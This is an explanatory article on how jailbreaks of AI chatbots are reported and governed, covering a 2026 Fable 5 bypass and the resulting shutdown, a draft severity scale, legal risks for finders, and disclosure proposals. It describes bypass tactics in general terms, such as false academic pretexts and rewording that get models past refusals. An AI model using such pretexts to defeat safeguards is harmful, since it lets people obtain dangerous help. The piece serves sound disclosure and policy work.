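Officials were most worried about that possibility. One told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* similarly describes a fear that the model's hacking abilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. These concerns would answer Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 if the bypass gave users access to those abilities, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

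The officials' alarm was understandable, though. The warning came from what Sacks called "a highly credible trusted partner", which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and little obvious reason to harm it. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous the underlying model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher, who remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it.

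An official who believed those warnings could reasonably want a pause while somebody checked the report. A 90-minute deadline with no written explanation is harder to justify, if Anthropic's source described it correctly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems.

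The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The terms of the order fit the dispute over access to Mythos better than they fit the bypass. They restricted access by nationality, although an American could use the bypass too, and they covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards to get around.

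### What it took to restore access

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't say that.

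Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these promises partly as an extension of work it was already doing, so it is unclear which, if any, the government demanded.

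The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. After the relaunch, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this was the harm to defenders she had warned about. The administration was right that Anthropic could block the technique, but doing so got in the way of honest work, as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic hasn't said how many more harmless requests the classifier stops, so outsiders can't judge whether blocking the technique was worth the disruption.

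### What finders can learn from the case

David Kuszmar took the Time Bandit jailbreak to the FBI and CISA and found no interest. Jassy reached the Treasury Secretary in a day. Severity doesn't easily explain the difference, since Time Bandit got a model to discuss plainly forbidden subjects, while Amazon's technique got a model to repair code. Jassy ran one of the country's largest companies and was already on the phone to the White House. The bounty programme 0DIN wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks when this one made headlines. An ordinary finder who writes to a government agency should probably expect the same lack of interest that Kuszmar met.

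The government had no regular way to check what Jassy told it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Officials would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity before deciding what to do. Trying the Amazon technique on GPT-5.5 would have tested Anthropic's main argument before the shutdown. With a procedure and more time, Anthropic's engineers could presumably have done this in front of officials on Friday afternoon.

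A finder who reports a bypass to the government also loses control of what happens next. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon's own cloud customers lost access to the model, and an Amazon engineer said colleagues joked that their company had "snitched". The cutoff also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

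The bypass also became public. Anthropic had to describe it to argue that it was harmless, and did so on the first night. Moussouris gave a fuller account within days. Anyone who read these accounts knew enough to try the bypass, which did little harm only because Fable 5 was offline. A government that publicly threatens a vendor but leaves the model online could cause the same disclosure while people can still try the bypass.

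The case gives vendors a strong reason to answer finders quickly. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. Anthropic has since opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks and said it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Someone who finds a hacking-related bypass of Fable 5 is therefore more likely to get a reply now.

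Security professionals who rely on a model may also hesitate to report a minor bypass if doing so could lead to a shutdown or a stricter filter. Moussouris says every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards. A competitor could exaggerate a bypass to officials to try to get a rival's product withdrawn. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Such fears might help explain why Pliny the Liberator withheld a technique in July despite doubting that its release would add danger, but that is a guess. Nobody has published figures on whether finders now report more or less.

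### Scoring the bypass

The dispute left Anthropic and the government without a shared way to rate the bypass's severity. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the finder's employer helped write it. Anthropic published the draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

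Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of the draft's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four factors and adds up the results. The scores below, given in words, are an unofficial interpretation of the draft based on the published accounts of the bypass.

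| Factor | What it measures | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker public models did the same work |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Low; it worked on several flaws but is not known to have unlocked other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly high; the request is ordinary, but producing the scripts took manual work |
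| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Full marks once Anthropic and Moussouris had described it |

Under the draft, the assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, despite its high scores for ease and discoverability.

If the assessor thinks the bypass gives attackers even slightly more capability than they already had, the other factors begin to matter. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 4. The bypass might score 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability, a total of 9. A secret universal jailbreak that gives expert help with many kinds of attack, but takes weeks of skilled work to use, might score 4, 4, 1 and 0 on the same factors. Its total is also 9, although it could do far more damage if it leaked.

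This happens because the scale adds the scores. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps each attacker multiplied by how many attackers use it, so a jailbreak that helps very little does fairly little harm even if it is easy and well known. Adding the scores lets ease and publicity make up for low uplift. The stopping rule prevents this only when the uplift is exactly zero. The draft also lets an assessor raise the final rating above the calculated one but never lower it, so the assessor can't correct a total that looks too high.

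The listed reasons for raising a rating include the lack of a quick fix when a jailbreak relies on a fundamental ability of the model. This criterion fits Moussouris's view of the bypass almost exactly, but she thought the bypass couldn't be fixed because it was ordinary defensive work. An assessor would have to distinguish abilities that are hard to block and dangerous from those that are hard to block because honest users need them.

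Officials who thought the bypass released Mythos-level hacking would have given capability gain the highest score, and the scores for ease and discoverability would have raised the total further. The scale would have shown that the two sides differed mainly over the capability gain score. It couldn't have settled that disagreement in June, but a test on harder code could have helped.

Capability gain also changes over time. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but the same output today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating of a bypass may therefore fall even if the model hasn't changed.

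The same rule could let vendors dismiss a bypass that works on every leading chatbot. The draft counts other AI models among the tools attackers already have, but it doesn't make clear whether this includes models that give the help only after a jailbreak. If it does, each vendor could point to the others' models and rate the bypass at zero. Anthropic avoided this problem in June because it said the other models needed no bypass, but the problem would arise with Inception and similar techniques. The draft also considers whether a jailbreak helps experts as well as novices, so it may give little weight to simple bypasses that mostly help people with no expertise.

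Resilient Cyber objects that vendors would score jailbreaks of their own products and suggests that an independent body such as OWASP should maintain the scale. It also points out that the same jailbreak matters much more in a model that can control a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, a difference the draft doesn't score.

CNAS proposes four factors for judging a jailbreak: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it survives long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can get or reproduce it. It gives no formula for combining them. An official applying them to the Fable 5 bypass would still have to weigh the fact that almost anyone can reproduce it against Anthropic's evidence that it barely helps an attacker.

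## What legal risks and protections does a finder have?

Anyone who reports a bypass also admits to having used it. In the United States, the most likely penalty is losing an account. Criminal charges or a lawsuit over an ordinary sentence typed into a chatbot are much less likely, though no law clearly rules them out. Some of a model's answers may also be illegal to keep.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

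Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies. A tester who poses as a student to ask about a poison has probably broken the rules, even though a real student who gives the same explanation truthfully is using the chatbot normally. Their messages may be identical, so the company may ban either or neither.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Some companies have actually banned researchers. For example, the image-generator company Midjourney banned one of the researchers behind an article on "visual plagiarism" after he reported his first results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning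 about legal action to its terms. Some researchers also fear losing the chance of a job at the companies they test, according to the speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI.

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a user with a valid account who asks a forbidden question has not gone beyond their access. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits, so some doubt remains. The doubt is greater for someone who returns under a new account after a ban, because the company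 has plainly withdrawn permission.

### Is a jailbreak "circumvention"?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Because software can be copyrighted, researchers worried that getting past a chatbot's refusal might count as circumvention. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one to cover testing the trustworthiness of AI systems.

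In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing researchers an exemption because it thought they didn't need one. It reasoned that a measure controls access only if users normally have to supply something, such as a password, to get in. Filters, hidden instructions and refusal training don't work like that, since an almost endless variety of prompts passes through them every day. The Office also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents anything, because nothing showed that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. Any penalty comes from how the company interprets its own terms of service.

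Of the jailbreaks it considered, the Office thought long strings of odd characters came closest to traditional circumvention, but it doubted that even those qualified. A polite false excuse is even less like circumvention. The Office reached a similar conclusion about opening a new account after a ban, citing court decisions that using valid login details isn't circumvention, but said it was not approving the practice. Breaking into the login system itself could be illegal.

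Researchers also had little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. They cited a study that had to limit its tests of Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. The Office replied that Baidu's control of its own service had caused the problem, so an exemption wouldn't have helped. It also worried that granting an exemption would imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

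The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought a jailbreak prompt does circumvent a measure if it gets a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal those instructions therefore faces slightly more legal risk under section 1201 than someone who gets it to write a scam message, although the scam message may do more harm.

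Lawyers who had campaigned for the exemption called the decision a partial win. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Chopra wrote that researchers threatened under section 1201 could now cite the decision in reply. They also stressed that it created no safe harbour and that other research techniques could still carry risk under section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Office based its view on the conduct described to it in 2024, and a court could disagree.

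The next round of section 1201 exemptions is under way. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters may reply until 22 March, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Exemptions renewed in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research law, described an exemption for AI trustworthiness research as the community's active request. In the last round, the Office found that supporters had not identified a project that somebody abandoned because of section 1201. Their case would be stronger if they could name one.

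### Answers that are illegal to keep

Sexual images of children pose the clearest legal risk to a finder, because keeping them as evidence can be a crime. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that look like a real child, and has no general exception for safety testing. It offers a narrow defence to someone who has fewer than three images, shows them to nobody except law enforcement, and promptly destroys or reports them. Some countries, including Canada, also ban certain written sexual material about children.

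A finder who gets an image generator past this safeguard by accident should therefore stop at once, and should not send the image to the vendor or a journalist as proof. The vendor can investigate using only the prompt, the time and the model's name. Nobody should deliberately test this safeguard without specific legal authority.

Other answers carry less risk, but the rules vary by country. In the UK, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism can count as excuses, but that may not help a hobbyist who saves a model's bomb-making instructions. Finders rarely need the full answer, because its first few lines usually show that the jailbreak worked.

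### Which promises cover jailbreaks?

The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance. *Policy Pulse* reported that the policy was still in force as of May 2026 but didn't bind courts, civil plaintiffs or the states.

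Most company promises share the Justice Department's focus on security. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Vendors haven't settled whether that includes jailbreaks, and several deny that jailbreaks are security flaws. In 2024, the telecommunications agency asked the Copyright Office to read similar words in the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to cover some harmful AI output. The Office declined, partly because nobody had formally requested that change.

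In January 2026, HackerOne introduced terms meant to close this gap. It now offers companies two standard promises to adopt, one for conventional security research and one for AI research. The second covers probing a model's behaviour, including "safety bypasses", according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026).

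| Protection | Whom it restrains | Does it cover a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's 2022 policy | Federal prosecutors | Unclear, as it concerns security research |
| Existing copyright exemption for security research | Anyone using section 1201 against a researcher | Unclear, and probably not needed for prompts alone |
| IBM's policy | IBM | Only if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
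| HackerOne's conventional safe harbour | Companies that adopt it | Only if the jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Companies that adopt it | Yes |

New programmes include the conventional promise by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI one. A company that adopts it and displays the AI badge on its HackerOne page could still exclude its chatbot or refuse jailbreak reports, so a finder should check both the badge and the programme's scope. The AI promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the promise doesn't bind the model's developer.

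Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability and doing no more than is needed to prove it exists. That limit suits server break-ins, where one success is proof, better than jailbreaks, where one success may be luck and a useful report needs dozens of attempts. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as "reportable", because Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty but accepts them by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite this kind of exclusion as a reason safe harbours may not clearly apply.

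### Does a vendor have to tell anyone?

In most cases, a report of a simple bypass doesn't oblige the vendor to notify the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. They also include cases where someone is hurt because model weights were stolen or altered or a developer lost control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A user getting past a model's refusal fits none of these categories unless a disaster follows. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees but not outside finders.

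New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but otherwise follows it closely, so the answer in New York is probably the same.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has a lower threshold for reporting. Signatories have to report serious incidents, which can include a single death or serious harm to one person's health. If a teenager were badly hurt after following advice that a chatbot gave in response to a false claim of academic purpose, the injury could count in Europe but not in California, though the bypass alone would not count. Signatories also have to update their risk assessment of a model when they have reason to think it no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for weapons might require an update, but another excuse that gets the model to write a scam message would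 not.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The Act was written with conventional security flaws in mind, and it is doubtful that a jailbreak of an online chatbot qualifies.

A vendor can therefore usually ignore a report and tell nobody about it without breaking any of these rules. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks goes further than the state laws require.

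### Do vendors stay silent because they fear lawsuits?

Someone harmed with a chatbot's help might sue its developer for negligence. They would have to show, among other things, that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. If the developer had written back to thank a finder for reporting a jailbreak, that reply would help the plaintiff by proving that the developer knew about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers therefore have a perverse incentive not to acknowledge reports.

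Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of liability can deter developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. SpaceXAI sent only an automated response to Barton-Cooper's report about chemical weapons.

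The scholars' warning is about records a company creates itself, but a finder's email is already a record, and the finder has a copy. Ignoring it would probably look worse in court than answering it, so a well-advised company might worry more about not replying. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that the company cares about liability, but not that this concern affects how its staff answer email. SpaceXAI may simply be understaffed.

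The responses to Thomas Rivasseau's made-up code are, if anything, evidence against the theory, though two companies and one finder are too few to disprove it. OpenAI, which had backed the liability bill in April, was the most responsive vendor in May, while Anthropic, which had lobbied against the bill from the start, was less responsive. Internal messages released in a lawsuit could provide much better evidence, particularly if they showed lawyers advising staff not to reply.

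### Accidental and professional finders

An accidental finder in the United States faces little legal risk. Someone who got past a refusal by honestly explaining a question has used the product as intended, and the Copyright Office's reasoning makes a claim under section 1201 unlikely. The realistic risk is a ban, which could mean losing their saved conversations, so it makes sense to copy anything important before reporting. Their legal position is less clear if they repeat the bypass to see whether it was a fluke, because that is deliberate testing. They can instead report the single occurrence and leave it to the vendor to reproduce.

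Professional testers have to repeat prompts because measuring a success rate reliably may take hundreds of them, often sent by a program. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that many terms of service forbid "automatic data collection". A ban can also end a project halfway through, and a promise of legal protection doesn't necessarily prevent a ban. Before starting, professionals should therefore ask for written permission that specifies the models, the accounts, the use of automated queries and whether they may publish.

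Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that few companies actively protected outside AI research, so many testers will have to work without that protection or choose another target. UK law also still gives security professionals no statutory defence, whereas a campaign group quoted in *Policy Pulse* lists eight places, including France, Germany and the United States, that have secured legal protections for them. A British tester who works on an American chatbot may need advice on both countries' laws, which a university or security company can afford more easily than a freelancer.

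## What rules have been proposed, and how would they treat a simple bypass?

A finder with full legal protection still has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Since 2024, researchers, testing organisations and two UK government bodies have proposed rules to guide that decision. Most focus on getting reports to people who can act on them. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done the most to work out when to notify the vendor first and when to tell the public immediately.

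### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues thought AI couldn't have one general definition of a flaw, as software has for vulnerabilities, because the same behaviour can be a fault in one model and intended in another. Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and scope stated in the system's model card, a document in which the vendor describes what the system is for and what its limits are. The card has to cover the whole product, including its filters. If a vendor writes that a filter stops hate speech, a user who gets hate speech past the filter has found a flaw, even if the underlying model could always produce it.

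A report goes through up to three stages:

1. The vendor checks that the finder's prompts and the model's answers support the report.
2. The vendor decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can also reject the report because the examples are unrepresentative, or ask for more.
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent experts, who can examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder. If they uphold the report, the vendor has to start work on a fix.

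The system would keep the examples from accepted reports and rerun them periodically, because a flaw can return in a later version. Such a check might have caught the Inception prompts that reportedly worked on Claude again after Anthropic had marked them resolved.

The weak point is that the vendor writes the card. Cattell and colleagues let vendors exclude known problems that they have no intention or ability to fix within a year, so Google could move its present exclusion of jailbreaks into a card. A "common use" clause limits this by bringing a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the card doesn't mention it. A vendor therefore couldn't exclude homework help or emotional support, but it might still list jailbreaks as a known weakness. Even then, the panel could recommend publishing the problem because of its potential impact.

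*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vendors accept reports of a broad range of flaws, submitted on a standard form. According to Longpre and Appel, the form records the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, which of the vendor's policies it violates, and tags that help the vendor prioritize. A report about a model's answers should also state how often the bad answer appears.

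*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute, explored how far methods from software security could help with AI safeguards. The two bodies considered two arrangements, which Rowe names in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. In software, the main difference is that bounty programmes pay. The NCSC and the Institute left each vendor to set the scope of its programme.

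The two bodies advise vendors to define the scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success, and to address known weaknesses before launch. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. For a simple bypass, the vendor might need only the conversation's ID.

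The NCSC and the Institute also listed questions they couldn't yet answer, and a person who has found a simple bypass needs those answers. They asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a business has deployed the model, how to handle attacks that work on several vendors' models, and how public these programmes should be.

### Getting one report to every vendor

A finder who wants to warn every affected vendor currently has to write to each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could mean filling in forms for a day or more.

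Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each flaw report to the affected developers, the sites that host models, the companies that build products on them, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the delay and handle vendors' requests to extend it.

Nobody has built the Center, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, have built a tool that does part of its job. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's bug bounty, to 53, in a form from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

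- Has the flaw already harmed anyone or anything?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the user to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the models involved. The user can change the list or download the report without sending it. By default, the tool keeps no copy.

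A jailbreak report could go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for software reports. Specialists at CERT/CC and on the university's AI security incident team review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a note and assign the flaw a CVE identifier. CERT/CC's usual timetable and its right to decline minor reports would presumably apply.

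This route would have saved David Kuszmar some of the weeks he spent looking for someone to take the Time Bandit report. But when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and users still had to send the file to the rest themselves. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker responses.

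Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse with more authority than a routing tool. It would accept reports all year, check each submitter's identity, and grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were actually dangerous. It would then notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix.

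After the embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a vendor-funded bounty, and release figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the vendor takes to fix them. Those figures would include results currently kept secret under confidentiality agreements.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask vendors for some changes that don't depend on a new organisation. Confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let finders warn governments and other vendors, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Vendors should publish the scale they use to grade jailbreaks. A finder who disagrees with a grade should ideally be able to appeal to an independent expert. To overrule the expert, a vendor would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the decision in published statistics.

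### Sharing between vendors

Vendors could also warn each other directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to use it routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. They suggest that vendors share both jailbreaks and the datasets they use to train filters.

A vendor would need to share very little about a simple bypass. *Rapid Response* showed that one successful example can be enough to build an effective filter, so a vendor that received a single prompt could have a filter in testing within days.

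It is less clear that vendors want to help each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence in their survey that vendors share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A vendor that has fixed a bypass gains a small advantage if its rivals haven't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks lets finders report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. This is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the vendors' goodwill.

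The number of recipients is another difficulty. *Policy Pulse* warned in May 2026 that programmes should decide in advance how long an embargo should last when a universal jailbreak affects "every API consumer", or every business that connects its software to the model. A jailbreak disclosed to thousands of businesses won't stay secret for long. It would probably work better to send the prompts to the model developers on the same day and only warn their business customers that a certain kind of request may get past the safeguards, though even that could give away a simple excuse.

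### Transluce's dividing line

On 27 August 2026, Transluce published its policy for the vulnerabilities it discovers. Evaluators who follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, must publish such a policy and act on it (requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it). Two evaluators could presumably both comply and still treat the same bypass differently.

Transluce divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

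- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and would get meaningful uplift from it.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Few jailbreaks qualify because Transluce includes only the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that get a model to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

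For these, Transluce will generally tell the vendor first and publish within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the vendor is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other vendors whose models could have the same weakness. The limit is shorter than Project Zero's current 90 days, but twice the 30 days Anthropic will allow for serious software flaws from January 2027. Sixty days looks generous for updating a filter to block a simple bypass, but it may be too short to retrain a model.

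Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards are behavioural flaws. They include flattery, manipulation, extremism and harm to users' mental health. Transluce doesn't promise vendors advance notice of these. It decides each case by asking questions such as:

- Does a reasonable, specific fix exist, or is the problem scientifically unsolved?
- Is the vendor likely to make the fix within a reasonable period?
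- Would secrecy during that period help the public, or would publicity help people choose safer products without giving much help to malicious actors?

These are good questions because they test whether an embargo would achieve anything. The question about secrecy resembles Peter Swire's comparison of how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

Transluce also allows itself several exceptions. It can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as how to make a dangerous weapon, particularly if nobody can patch the model. It can withhold some attack prompts even from the vendor, to test later whether a fix works on prompts the vendor hasn't seen. When it tests a system under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement may override the policy.

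Transluce may also withhold advance notice from vendors that lack a disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Because few companies actively protect outside AI research, this exception could apply to many of them. The exception gives vendors a reason to protect researchers, but people outside the company may be harmed if Transluce publishes a serious bypass without warning.

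Transluce's policy doesn't explicitly account for how easily other people would find a flaw. The same 60-day limit applies to a weapons jailbreak that took a specialist team months to build and to one that a curious student could find in an afternoon. The limit is only a maximum, so Transluce could publish the easy one sooner, but the policy doesn't commit it to do so. A finder who borrows this approach should therefore also estimate how many people would find the bypass unaided, because the point at which publishing becomes better than waiting depends on that number.

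The other gap concerns dangerous flaws with no feasible fix. On a strict reading, a jailbreak of this kind that gives help with weapons isn't a security vulnerability, so Transluce doesn't have to notify the vendor in advance. It would probably use its exception for dangerous information to withhold the details. That would be sensible, but it depends on Transluce's judgement in a case where a fixed rule would be most reassuring.

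### How much detail to publish

MLCommons publishes a benchmark of how well models resist many attacks, so its decision about what to disclose differs from that of someone reporting a single bypass. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it says it treated every publication decision as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For each subject, it considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information or by a lack of physical materials.

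This led MLCommons to different conclusions about two very sensitive subjects. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models it tests. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model, but only once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such abuse would find the results valuable. In the current version, it withholds each model's results on every subject because its automated judge still makes too many mistakes.

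Under this policy, a business can compare models' overall scores but can't learn which model most often helps with weapons. The researchers who tested poems as a jailbreak told customers more by publishing success rates for each company, although such figures also show attackers where to start. Hiding the name of the weakest chatbot protects very little when someone can try a bypass on five chatbots in ten minutes. It makes more sense for complicated attacks, where each attempt takes considerable work.

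Canada's AI safety institute has recommended a similar compromise, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Evaluators would be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as insights into jailbreaks.

### Three invented bypasses

Suppose three people each find a bypass that takes one sentence of ordinary language, and none of them has told anyone.

- **Self-harm:** a user mentions a school project, and a chatbot gives advice on self-harm that it had just refused to give.
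- **Weapons:** a simple rewording gets several vendors' models to help with a biological weapon.
- **Insults:** a mild trick gets a chatbot to insult the user.

None of the proposals discusses these exact cases, so the table gives the most likely result under each.

| Proposal | Self-harm | Weapons | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell and colleagues: model cards and an appeal panel | A flaw if the card or a common use covers it | A flaw under almost any card, with a separate report to each vendor | A flaw only if the card promises polite or child-friendly answers |
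| Longpre and Appel: coordination centre | Goes to the developer and companies that use the model, then to the public | Goes to all affected companies, and the centre sets the delay | Accepted, with low priority |
| NCSC and AI Security Institute: bypass programmes | Depends on the vendor's scope | Probably in scope | Probably out of scope |
| Longpre and colleagues: FLARE-AI, with a report to CERT/CC | Accepted by the tool; CERT/CC might take it on | CERT/CC would probably notify all affected vendors and publish after about 45 days | Accepted by the tool, but CERT/CC would probably decline it |
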